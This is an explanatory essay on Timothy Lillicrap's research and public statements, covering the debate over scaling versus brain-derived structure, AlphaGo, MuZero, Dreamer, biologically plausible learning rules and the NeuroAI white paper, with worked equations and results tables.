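# Timothy Lillicrap on scaling, world models and the path to general agents

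## Timothy Lillicrap, his public record and the terms of the question

Timothy Lillicrap is a neuroscientist and machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind. He co-wrote the papers on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and later work on MuZero and Dreamer, agents that learn their own model of their surroundings. He also studies how brains learn.

Lillicrap took his first degree in cognitive science and artificial intelligence at the University of Toronto, then a doctorate at Queen's University in Canada in systems neuroscience, the study of how circuits of neurons produce behaviour. He moved to Oxford as a postdoctoral researcher in 2012 and joined DeepMind as a research scientist in 2014. He became a Director of Research there in 2023, according to the biography printed with his Princeton talk, *Learning Models of the Environment for Reinforcement Learning*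 (Lillicrap, 2024). CIFAR, a Canadian body that funds long-running research groups, lists the same post in its profile *Timothy Lillicrap*, on a page with a 2026 copyright notice. CIFAR also names him as co-director of its programme Learning in Machines & Brains. Two of the three papers it highlights are about how brains might learn, and the third is about Dreamer.

### Scaling, or structure from brains

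A general agent is a system that can pursue many goals in many environments. AI researchers disagree about how to build one. Some favor scaling, which means improving a learning system by adding data, computation and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) while keeping the method largely the same. The version closest to Lillicrap's work would scale reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns to act by trial, guided by a reward signal. It would combine RL with a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. Others think that learning at any scale will fall short without structure taken from brains, such as their memory systems or the rules by which connections between neurons change.

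Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, holds a strong form of the first view. In a May 2026 lecture reported by MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), he argued that building knowledge into a system "plateaus and even inhibits further progress", and that progress eventually comes from scaling computation through search and learning. He was less sure whether large language models fit this thesis. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also rely on the human knowledge in their training text.

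The two answers are easier to combine than the quarrel suggests. Lillicrap and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording show one way to do so in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They start by observing that a few screens of code can define a network that learns to play Go well, yet after training nobody can explain how it selects one move over another. They therefore divide such a system into a short recipe and a large body of data. The recipe specifies the architecture (how the network's units connect), the loss function (the measure of error), the learning rule and the search method, while almost everything else in the system comes from the data.

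They think a similar division applies to brains. Genes set up anatomy and learning rules, and experience fills in the rest. Their example is that nobody is born knowing about balloons. On this account, a researcher could copy a learning rule from the brain, put it into the recipe and scale the result like any other. Researchers still disagree about how much of the recipe has to come from brains, and whether engineers would find the useful parts anyway.

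The argument leaves open how long the recipe is. Lillicrap and Kording say human DNA holds at most six billion bits of information, about 750 megabytes, and add that much of it is redundant or unrelated to the brain. Even a small fraction of those 750 megabytes would leave room for a good deal of inborn structure.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In RL, an agent observes its environment, acts, and receives rewards. A reward is a number that scores what just happened. In Go, the reward is usually +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 before the end of the game.

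The policy is the part of an agent that maps observations to actions. Lillicrap and Kording give a policy for noughts and crosses that consists of three ordered rules and never loses, although the game can unfold in 255,168 ways. They know of no comparably short policy for Go.

A value function estimates the total future reward to expect from a situation. If a player wins 70% of games from a certain Go position and loses the other 30%, the value of that position is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

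Model-free RL improves the policy from experienced rewards without predicting what the environment will do. A commuter who tries several routes for a month and settles on the quickest is learning this way. Model-based RL uses predictions of the environment to plan or to train the policy. A commuter who compares the routes on a map before leaving home is using a model to plan.

It may seem odd that an agent can get better at acting in a world it cannot predict. Lillicrap (2018), in the slides for *Recent advances in model-free and model-based reinforcement learning*, went through the standard explanation. Write θ for the parameters of the policy, and τ for everything that happens in one trial: the situations s₁, s₂ and so on, and the actions a₁, a₂ and so on. The probability of τ is a long product with two kinds of factor. One kind is the policy's probability of choosing an action in a given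 situation, π(aₜ|sₜ). The other is the environment's probability of producing the next situation in response. If R(τ) is the total reward of the trial, the aim is to raise its average, J(θ), and calculus gives the direction in which to change θ:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · ∇ log P(τ) ]

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms in that sum do not contain θ, so their derivatives are zero, and only the policy's terms are left:

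∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

Lillicrap wrote on the slide, "The environment dynamics disappear from the policy gradient." The agent runs a trial, then makes each action it took more probable in proportion to the reward of the whole trial. It does not need a model of how the environment responds to its actions.

The drawback is noise, because a lucky win reinforces the bad moves in it along with the good ones. One of the examples on Lillicrap's slides needed hundreds of millions of steps of experience. Value functions reduce the noise by letting the agent compare each result with the one it expected and learn only from the difference. A model of the environment could reduce the experience needed even more, since the agent can try actions in the model first. But in 2018 Lillicrap was wary of models that an agent has to learn for itself. He warned that planners will exploit a model's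 mistakes by finding plans that look good only because the model is wrong.

An inductive bias is anything built into a learner before it sees data that makes it favour some solutions over others. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small pattern detectors at every point of an image or a game board, so once it has learned a shape in one corner, it can recognise it in the others. Scaling such a network might mean doubling its layers and training it on ten times as many games, but it would still apply each detector at every point. Scaling therefore adds resources to a learner but always keeps some set of inductive biases.

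### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo used nearly all of these parts at once, which makes it a convenient reference case, and Lillicrap himself came back to it in talk after talk. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, built it around "policy networks" that select moves and "value networks" that evaluate positions. The program came together in four steps:

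1. A policy network learned to predict the moves of human experts from records of their games.
2. A copy of that network played against earlier versions of itself, and RL made the moves from won games more probable. DeepMind's researchers call this self-play.
3. A value network learned from self-play games to predict the winner from the position on the board.
4. During a match the program planned by tree search, looking ahead through many possible sequences of moves and comparing where they led. The policy network trained on human games proposed moves worth exploring. The value network, together with quick simulated games, judged the positions that the search reached.

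In the fourth step, the program can look ahead only if it knows exactly which position follows from each move. The rules of Go determine this, and AlphaGo's programmers wrote them into the program. AlphaGo was model-based in that sense, but it did not have to learn its model.

AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs, according to the abstract of *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

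A year and a half later, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, removed human games from the training. AlphaGo Zero began with random play and a single network that proposed moves and predicted the winner. In each self-play game, tree search used the network to choose moves, and because the search looked ahead, its choices were better than the network's initial proposals. The network then trained to match the search's choices and to predict who had won. The improved network made the next round of search stronger, and the cycle repeated. Axios reported in *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) that after three days of training, the new program beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to nil.

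In a commentary published alongside the paper, the computer scientist Satinder Singh concluded that AI systems based on RL can do much better than systems that rely on human expertise. The match is good evidence for that in Go, but AlphaGo Zero also had a redesigned network and a simpler search, so the score alone cannot show how much of the gain came from dropping the human games. The match is much weaker evidence about general agents. AlphaGo Zero kept the exact rules, the tree search and the convolutional design, so it still had a lot of built-in structure, though none of it came from human players, and Go is a single task with a clear winner and no hidden information.

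Lillicrap drew this boundary himself in the Princeton abstract, where he wrote that AlphaGo's planning "required a perfect simulator of the game rules" and that no such simulator exists for robotics or natural language.

### What he has put on record

Lillicrap's statements about where AI is going are short and scattered. The 2018 slides are mostly equations and headings, with a few bullet points of opinion. The later sources are talk abstracts of about a paragraph each. Lillicrap (2019), in *New models and algorithms for addressing limitations in deep reinforcement learning*, a talk at Stanford, credited deep RL with wins at Go, chess and the video game StarCraft. He added that animal and human brains still "outstrip our best artificial agents" on tasks that require data efficiency, memory, planning in unknown environments or long-term credit assignment (working out which of many earlier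 actions led to a late reward). A 2020 abstract concerns learned models. Lillicrap (2023), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and the Future of Language Models*, a talk at Harvard, turned to language models, and the Princeton abstract followed in April 2024.

Abstracts are awkward evidence because a speaker writes them before the talk, for a particular audience that can shape what they say. The abstracts for Lillicrap's 2020 talk, *Deep learning for model-based RL*, and his 2024 Princeton talk have almost identical openings, and both go on to discuss AlphaGo's need for perfect rules. He ended the 2020 abstract by writing that the new algorithms offer hints about how brains might plan, but in 2024 he wrote that they offer hints about the next wave of language models. This change proves little by itself, since the 2020 audience was a forum for theoretical neuroscience and the 2024 audience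 was a computer science department, though his interests may well have changed in those four years.

He has spoken at greater length in recordings. The 2020 talk ran for 70 minutes, and the organiser provided a recording, according to World Wide (2020), a site that lists online seminars. Lillicrap's *Learning models for representations and planning* (2019), from the machine-learning conference ICLR, is also on video. The closest thing to an interview is the Data Skeptic podcast episode *Understanding Neural Networks*, in which he discussed the paper with Kording and, according to the programme notes, "several other big questions".

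There is very little from the most recent years. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *MBCT Seminar* (2025) announced a Stanford talk by him for 14 April 2025, but the listing still has "Talk Title TBA" in place of a subject. The Princeton abstract is therefore the latest of these solo statements with any content, and by the end of 2026 it was more than two and a half years old.

The rest of the record consists of papers written with other people. ML Anthology's index page *Lillicrap, Timothy* lists 40 publications, on subjects as far apart as controlling Android phones and the mathematical reasoning of language models. Not every sentence in them is necessarily his opinion. It is reasonable to count what he said alone, in talks and slides, as his view, and what he wrote with a few others as a view he shares. The paper with Kording is the clearest case of a shared view, since it has only two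 authors and each presumably agreed with the whole argument.

Papers with long author lists are weak evidence of what any one author believes. Lillicrap is sixteenth of 20 authors on the 2016 AlphaGo paper and twelfth of 17 on the AlphaGo Zero paper, which shows little more than that he worked on the projects. A 2018 paper on an agent with a predictive memory is stronger evidence, even though it has 24 authors. His name comes last, where machine-learning papers usually list a senior researcher, and the announcement of his 2019 Stanford talk puts the paper first among the related papers. It is a fair guide to the research he thought worth pursuing, but it doesn't show who chose the wording.

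## How much brain-derived structure he thinks an agent needs

An engineer who wants to copy the brain could copy the knowledge an animal has before any training (for instance, that objects still exist when they are out of sight), the architecture (such as a separate memory store), or the learning rule that changes the connections between neurons. Lillicrap's position differs on each. He signed an argument against building in detailed knowledge. He helped design specialised architectures for several years, then helped show that a plain network could handle puzzles that seem to need planning. He has worked on brain-like learning rules since his time at Oxford, but mainly to explain brains.

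### Built-in knowledge

Children need far fewer examples than neural networks to learn a new concept. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and three colleagues attributed part of the difference to "start-up software", an early grasp of physics and of other people's minds. They wanted machines to have the same ingredients, and the ability to build causal models from reusable parts. They described themselves as agnostic about whether the ingredients are innate.

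Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind replied in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017), on which Lillicrap is seventh of 19 authors. They agreed that humanlike intelligence depends on rich internal models, but they wanted agents to learn those models instead of receiving them from an engineer, which they called autonomy.

If origins do not matter, they argued, engineers are free to write detailed knowledge straight into a system. Lake had done so in a program that learns handwritten characters and starts with the concept of a pen stroke. The same approach might work for physics and psychology, where scientists have worked out much of the theory. But nobody has a comparable theory of conversation, Japanese cooking or ice skating, and building knowledge of every such domain by hand looked unattainable. Learning systems had also overtaken hand-crafted ones at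 recognising objects, translating and playing games.

They also thought a learned model could be better than a hand-built one. An agent needs a model that helps it act, and such a model can be wrong in many details. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is too crude for particle physics but good enough for most of everyday life. An agent that learns its own model can make it as detailed as its tasks require and learn how to use it at the same time.

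A neural network could already draw plausible new versions of a character after seeing it once, but Lake's group objected to its "need for extensive pretraining". Botvinick and colleagues answered that Lake's program also depended on prior experience, that of the designer who gave it pen strokes. This is fair, but it shows only that neither program started from nothing. It doesn't show that pretraining is as efficient as a good designer or evolution, and Botvinick's commentary itself lists learning from limited data as a key challenge.

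The DeepMind group was also happy to build in assumptions, as long as these were generic, like those of a convolutional network. The two groups disagreed about how detailed the built-in part should be, but the DeepMind group suspected that they were on "slowly converging paths".

Some of the commentary's examples came from Lillicrap's own work, including a 2016 paper on which he is the last author. It described a network with an external memory that learned to classify new characters from a single example.

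### Architecture

The commentary left room for generic architecture, and Lillicrap spent the next few years adding some. ML Anthology lists *A Simple Neural Network Module for Relational Reasoning* (2017), *Relational Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Relational Inductive Biases* (2019) among his papers, and he is the last author of the first two. The module in the 2017 paper makes a network compare things in pairs. If o₁, o₂ and so on describe the objects in a scene, one small network g examines every pair, and a second network f turns the sum of the results into an answer:

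answer = f( Σᵢⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ) )

Suppose the question is whether a cube has the same colour as the ball behind it. An ordinary network might have to learn that comparison separately for many arrangements of objects, whereas g learns it once and applies it to every pair. The module has no built-in facts about cubes, balls or colours. It is only loosely brain-derived, because the idea of comparing pairs comes more from an abstract notion of reasoning than from anatomy.

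*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), on which Lillicrap is the last of 13 authors, took the opposite approach. Other researchers had built networks whose wiring imitates a planning algorithm, such as a search tree. Guez and colleagues tested whether a network would learn to plan without that help. They used model-free RL to train a stack of three convolutional modules, each with a memory that carries over from one moment to the next. The stack runs three times before every move.

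Their main task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. They judged planning by behaviour. An agent that plans should cope with new layouts, learn from fairly little data and do better when it has more time to think.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of levels it had never seen. Three networks with planning built into their design solved 84%, 57% and 56%. When the researchers restricted training to 10,000 levels, the network's success rate was only 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on familiar ones, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version. They had trained it on levels with four boxes, and its performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven. To test whether extra thinking time helped, they held the agent still for up to ten steps at the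 start of each level. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, although it had received no new information.

The score on new levels is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because an ordinary deep network with no memory between moves reached 96%. The thinking-time result is harder to explain without some kind of step-by-step computation. Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels, though it took longer. A tree search guided by a small network solved 94% in ten hours, while a larger version of the new network solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

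Planning structure also helped early in training. In a simple maze task, a network designed for planning solved 80% of mazes after a million steps, while a generic network solved 30%. After ten million steps, the generic network was slightly ahead, by 99% to 97%. This is roughly what one would expect if built-in structure substitutes for experience, so which network does better depends on how much experience the agent gets.

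The comparison closest to Lillicrap's earlier work used Boxworld, a puzzle about collecting keys in the right order, taken from the 2019 relational paper. The relational network can eventually learn Boxworld well, but after 200 million steps it had solved fewer than 10% of levels, while the generic network had solved about 80%.

The network was not entirely "generic", because it was still convolutional, which suits games on a grid. When the researchers replaced its modules with ones that ignore spatial layout, success on Sokoban fell to 74%. They also left open whether the method would work in environments of real-world complexity.

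Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, looked inside a network of this kind and found an internal plan that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead and had a causal effect on them. The network also walked in circles at the start of some levels, which gave it extra time to compute. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism. The network extends its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some of its connections encode how each action changes a position. Model-free RL had therefore produced part of a world model. This supports the 2019 paper's claim about planning. It also suggests that Lake was right that such tasks call for a model of the world, even if nobody has to build it in by hand.

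### The learning rule

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, the algorithm that works out how much each connection contributed to an error. Neuroscientists have long doubted that brains could run it. The error signal has to travel backwards through connections with exactly the same strengths as the forward ones, and no known mechanism keeps the two sets matched. It must also do so without disturbing the activity of the neurons it passes, which does not fit what is known about feedback in the brain.

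Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, showed that a network can learn even when its feedback connections don't match its forward connections. If W is the matrix of forward connections from one layer to the next and e is the error in the upper layer, backpropagation sends back Wᵀe. They instead sent back Be, where B is a fixed matrix of random numbers. This method, called feedback alignment, still requires a separate channel for errors.

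Target propagation does without most of that channel. Each layer receives a target, which is the activity it should have had, and adjusts its own connections to get closer to it. The version known as difference target propagation computes the target ĥ for layer l from the layer's actual activity h:

ĥₗ = hₗ + g(ĥₗ₊₁) − g(hₗ₊₁)

Here g stands for feedback connections that have learned to reconstruct a layer's activity from the layer above. The correction is the difference between the reconstruction from the activity the upper layer should have had and the reconstruction from its actual activity.

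In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, with Lillicrap as last author, tested these rules on three sets of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) and large photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet). They mostly avoided convolution, because it requires many neurons to share identical connection strengths. The table gives the percentage of test images that the best variant of each rule misclassified.

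| Learning rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1.17 | 32.41 | 71.43 |
| Feedback alignment | 1.26 | 37.44 | 93.08 |
| Difference target propagation | 1.46 | 39.47 | 98.34 |
| Simplified version with no backpropagated errors | 1.90 | 45.66 | 99.28 |

Random guessing on ImageNet would give an error rate of 99.9%, so target propagation had learned almost nothing there. The simplified version, which Bartunov and colleagues designed to remove the last use of backpropagation, did worst. They called the results "largely negative" but thought it premature to give up on target propagation, because engineers had spent years tuning network designs for backpropagation.

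They also considered whether the test was fair to brains, which have evolved structure that these networks lack. They answered that people learn complex tasks with little relation to anything in their evolution, so the brain probably has "a powerful, general-purpose learning algorithm". This is the most direct argument for learning over inborn structure in any of Lillicrap's papers about brains. It is plausible for reading or chess, but brains have had a very long time to evolve structure for recognising objects.

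In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap, Santoro, Geoffrey Hinton and two others restated the hypothesis. They proposed that feedback connections in the cortex change the activity of neurons, and that each neuron can use differences in activity as an approximate error signal. Target propagation works on the same principle, so the 2018 results counted against the existing versions of the idea but not against the idea itself.

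Results have improved since. *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) came close to backpropagation's performance on ImageNet with feedback connections that matched the forward ones only in sign. *Deep Learning Without Weight Transport* (2019), which Lillicrap co-wrote, came closer still with feedback connections that learn to match the forward ones. Both methods keep the separate channel for errors. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, modeled a possible biological form of that channel, in which dedicated neurons in the cortex carry the errors. Such models show how a brain could run backpropagation, but how real brains assign credit for an outcome is still unknown, as *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) acknowledges.

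Most of this work applies ideas from AI to neuroscience. Backpropagation succeeds in machines, so perhaps brains do something similar. None of these results gives engineers a reason to replace backpropagation.

### Describing a brain by its recipe

Lillicrap applied the same reasoning to neuroscience as a whole in two papers from 2019. One was the paper with Konrad Kording that divides a trained network into a short recipe and a large body of data. The other, *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, which lists Lillicrap second of 32 authors, proposes describing a brain by its objectives (what its learning improves), its learning rules and its architecture. Danijar Hafner, a co-author, said on the podcast TalkRL that these three parts let researchers in both fields share ideas. He did not expect the fields to end up with the same systems, because the best models for computer hardware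 probably differ from the brain's.

Lillicrap and Kording argued that neuroscientists should stop hoping, as many do, for a compact description of the brain's activity like the one that temperature and pressure give of a gas. Gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, they wrote, while each neuron may be unique and carry traces of an animal's whole life. They advised researchers who map neural wiring to study the large-scale anatomy and recurring circuits, which genes probably specify, rather than which individual neuron connects to which.

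It may be hard to infer a recipe from the mature brain it produced, though. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026) cites a large comparison in which models with quite different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual activity almost equally well. If so, recordings of a mature brain will not be enough to identify its recipe, and researchers would need to watch the brain learn. Lillicrap and Kording recommended much the same thing.

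### The NeuroAI white paper and the genome

In October 2022 Lillicrap signed *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola et al., 2022), which seems to support the opposite view. It called for large investments in research that joins neuroscience and AI. He is one of 27 authors, listed mostly in alphabetical order, so his position doesn't show how much he contributed. They wrote that a growing number of AI researchers doubted that "merely scaling up current approaches" would make AI robust in new situations. They also wrote that new inspiration from natural intelligence was quite likely necessary.

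Their goal was an embodied Turing test. An artificial animal, robotic or simulated, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump between trees. Zador and colleagues reasoned that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on perception and movement and very little time on abstract thought, so matching animals is most of the work of building general AI. But the order in which abilities evolved need not predict how hard they are to engineer. The white paper itself credited language models with substantial progress on Turing's original test, at a time when no system was close to passing the embodied one.

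The case for innate structure is stronger. According to Anthony Zador and colleagues, animals are born with most of the skills they need or learn them from very little experience, and no form of pretraining in 2022 came close to giving machines the same flexibility. Zador, the lead author, had already used the size of the genome to argue for innate structure in a 2019 essay, *A critique of pure learning*. If a human brain has 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, and it takes about 37 bits to identify one neuron, a full wiring diagram would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times the six billion bits that Lillicrap and Kording allow for human DNA. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. Zador concluded that evolution has selected rules that produce useful circuits before an animal learns anything, and that engineers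 should look for them.

Lillicrap and Kording start from the same small genome but stress how much must come from experience. The genome's size cannot settle which emphasis is right, because a short rule can produce an elaborate and useful circuit. The two arguments also concern different abilities. Lillicrap and Kording's concerns knowledge that nobody inherits, such as what a balloon is, while the other concerns basic skills, such as a foal's ability to stand within hours of birth. Someone could consistently accept Lillicrap and Kording's division between genes and experience while also attributing some basic skills to genes.

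On that reading, Lillicrap could sign both without contradiction. Botvinick also signed both the 2017 commentary and the white paper, and the commentary allowed for evolution as well as experience shaping an agent's models. The two papers still differ on how urgently AI needs neuroscience. The commentary predicted that learning systems would reach real-world complexity with fairly generic structure, while the white paper presents neuroscience as the likely source of the next advances. It even calls for help with the learning rule, on the grounds that brains assign credit over time far more efficiently than artificial networks do. The white paper was also an appeal for funding, which a neuroscientist could support without accepting all its premises.

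The embodied Turing test fits Lillicrap's earlier papers better than the argument around it does. Both the test and the Sokoban study evaluate an agent by its behavior. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, have since proposed a stricter standard, under which a model's internal activity must also match a brain's as closely as one individual's brain activity matches another's. The 2022 test doesn't require this, so an artificial beaver that learned to build dams from an enormous amount of simulated experience, with no circuit copied from any animal, would pass it.

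## World models, from given game rules to learned simulators

On a 2018 slide, Lillicrap warned that planners exploit a learned model's mistakes and wrote that such models are "difficult to leverage for benefits in complex environments".

Part of the difficulty is that errors build up. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and one mistake makes every later step wrong. A 15-step prediction is then right about 86% of the time (0.99¹⁵), and a 100-step prediction only about 37% of the time. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 100 steps in ten seconds.

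Exploitation makes this worse, because a planner picks the plan with the highest estimated value. If 1,000 plans are all worth nothing, and a model's estimate of each is off by a random amount, typically about one point, the average estimate will be close to zero but the highest will be around 3.2. A more thorough search compares more plans and so finds larger errors.

Lillicrap's slide listed two possible remedies. Researchers could build models that estimate their own uncertainty, or use a model-free component to determine when to rely on the model.

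### Four meanings of "world model"

Researchers use the term for at least four different things. Take a robot that has to push a cup across a table.

An engineer could write a physics simulator and enter the cup's weight, shape and friction. Like AlphaGo's model of Go, the simulator would have given rules, but it would rely on inexact measurements of friction, while the rules of Go are exact. Danijar Hafner, the Dreamer papers' lead author, told TalkRL host Chauhan that training a robot in such a simulator already counts as model-based. He thinks hand-written simulators work well for simple objects, but expects models learned from video to overtake them for things like kitchen drawers.

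The robot could instead learn a model that predicts only what it needs for planning: whether a push will earn a reward, which push to try next and how promising the result would be. Such a model could ignore the colour of the cup and the pattern on the tablecloth. MuZero learns this kind of model.

Dreamer's models learn by predicting observations. If a cup is pushed, for example, such a model has to predict what the camera will see, including whether the cup slides, tips or drops out of view.

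Finally, the robot might have no separate model. If it has learned through RL to push more gently near the edge of the table, its network may contain information about what happens when a cup falls. That knowledge would be implicit in the weights, as it was in the Sokoban networks that learned to plan without a built-in planner.

### MuZero

MuZero keeps AlphaGo's tree search but learns the model that the search uses. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), in *MuZero*, presented it as a successor to AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Lillicrap is eleventh of the 12 authors. The program has three learned functions:

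- h turns the current observation into a hidden state, a list of numbers: s₀ = h(o).
- g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: (r₁, s₁) = g(s₀, a₁).
- f takes a hidden state and predicts a policy and a value: (p, v) = f(s).

To choose a move, MuZero starts from s₀ and follows a path of imagined actions, favouring those to which f gives a high probability or that have led to good results earlier in the search. When it reaches an action it has not tried, it uses g to produce the next hidden state and f to evaluate that state, then updates its estimates for every earlier step on the path. After many repetitions, it plays a move that the search explored heavily, observes what happens and starts again.

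In training, MuZero runs the actions from real games through its dynamics function, g. It learns to make its predicted rewards match the real ones, its values match later results, and its policies match the moves its search chose. The hidden state doesn't have to look like a Go board. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the agent can make up whatever internal rules lead to the most accurate planning.

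Schrittwieser and his co-authors reported that MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without being given the rules. It also set a new record across 57 Atari video games, where planning with models had generally done badly.

MuZero deals with much of the 2018 problem. It makes a new plan from a real observation before every move, so its errors cannot build up over a whole game. It also acts on its plans, so a plan that looked good only because of a model error produces a bad result, which then becomes training data. But this correction depends on being able to try again easily after failing.

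### PlaNet and Dreamer

Hafner and Lillicrap were working on observation models in the same year as the slides. PlaNet (2018), on which Lillicrap is second author, learned a compact state from images and searched for good actions with the learned model each time it had to act. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, replaced that search with a policy trained in imagination. Their agent, Dreamer, repeats three steps:

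1. It trains the world model on a store of past experience.
2. It starts from situations in that store, imagines short sequences of actions and results, and uses them to train a policy and a value function.
3. It acts in the real environment and adds what happens to the store.

Dreamer predicts compact states rather than images, so it can efficiently generate thousands of sequences in parallel. It still learns these states by reconstructing images. Hafner and colleagues wrote that predicting rewards should be enough with a large and varied dataset, but that learning from observations helps when data are limited and rewards are rare.

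Short sequences limit the build-up of errors but could make the agent short-sighted. Dreamer therefore uses the value function to estimate the rewards beyond the end of the sequence. It combines imagined rewards and estimated values in the λ-return:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ [ (1 − λ) vₜ₊₁ + λ Rₜ₊₁ ]

Here rₜ is the reward for the step from state t, and vₜ₊₁ is the estimated value of the next state. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and λ sets how much weight goes to the rest of the imagined sequence instead of the value estimate. At the end of the sequence, R is the value estimate.

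Suppose the robot imagines two pushes, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. The first push earns a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. The value function assigns 0.6 to the state after the first push and 2 to the state after the second.

- At the end: R₃ = 2
- Second push: R₂ = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2) = 2.8
- First push: R₁ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 2.8) = 1.53

With λ = 0, the agent would rely on the low estimate of 0.6 and score the first push at only 0.54, whereas with λ = 1 it would rely on the whole imagined sequence and score the push at 2.52.

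Dreamer trains the value function to match these returns and the policy to increase them. Because the model is a neural network, Dreamer can use calculus to work out how a small change in each imagined action would change the return. Dreamer therefore uses a learned version of the environment's dynamics, which drop out of the ordinary policy gradient.

Dreamer averaged 823 points on 20 simulated control tasks after five million steps, compared with 332 for PlaNet. The best model-free agent scored 786 after 100 million steps, so Dreamer did slightly better with a twentieth of the experience.

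### The 2020 and 2024 talks

Lillicrap sounds more confident in the later abstracts than in the slides. In 2020 Lillicrap presented algorithms that learn their own models as the way to overcome AlphaGo's need for perfect rules. In 2024 Lillicrap named Dreamer and MuZero, described their models as "robust" and called model-based learning algorithms powerful and successful.

Neither abstract mentions planners exploiting errors, which was his main explanation in 2018. That may be because abstracts are short. But he also had good reason to change his mind by then, since MuZero and Dreamer, which he helped make, had both worked.

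### DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4

A second version of Dreamer played Atari games in 2020. Hafner told Chauhan that the goal of the third, DreamerV3, was an algorithm that works on new problems without tuning. DreamerV3 used one configuration across many kinds of task, and it learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools in a randomly generated world.

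According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), DreamerV3 needed 1,400 hours of play and no human examples. However, it had the advantage of reading its inventory directly and making tools with a single command instead of moving items with a mouse.

The same paper, from September 2025, introduced Dreamer 4, which learned to get diamonds without playing the game during training. A half-trained robot can damage itself and its surroundings, so Hafner and colleagues wanted an agent that could learn entirely from existing recordings. They trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions.

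Dreamer 4 first learns to predict the video. It then learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards, which come from events logged in the recordings, such as mining a block. Finally, it improves its policy by RL inside the world model. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test games, each an hour long, in which each agent reached each milestone. VPT is an earlier OpenAI agent that imitated 270,000 hours of web video. Gemma 3 is a Google model, pretrained on images and text, that Hafner and colleagues trained to imitate the players. The "before RL" column shows Dreamer 4's results without the final training stage.

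| Milestone | VPT | Gemma 3 | Dreamer 4 before RL | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
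| Furnace | 0.0 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The agent got diamonds in only seven of 1,000 games, so its success rate at making an iron pickaxe is a better guide to what each part of the training contributed. Imagination training raised that rate from 16.9% to 29.0% but made almost no difference to the easy milestones. Learning to predict video mattered at least as much. An agent that imitated the same players without first learning a world model made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of games.

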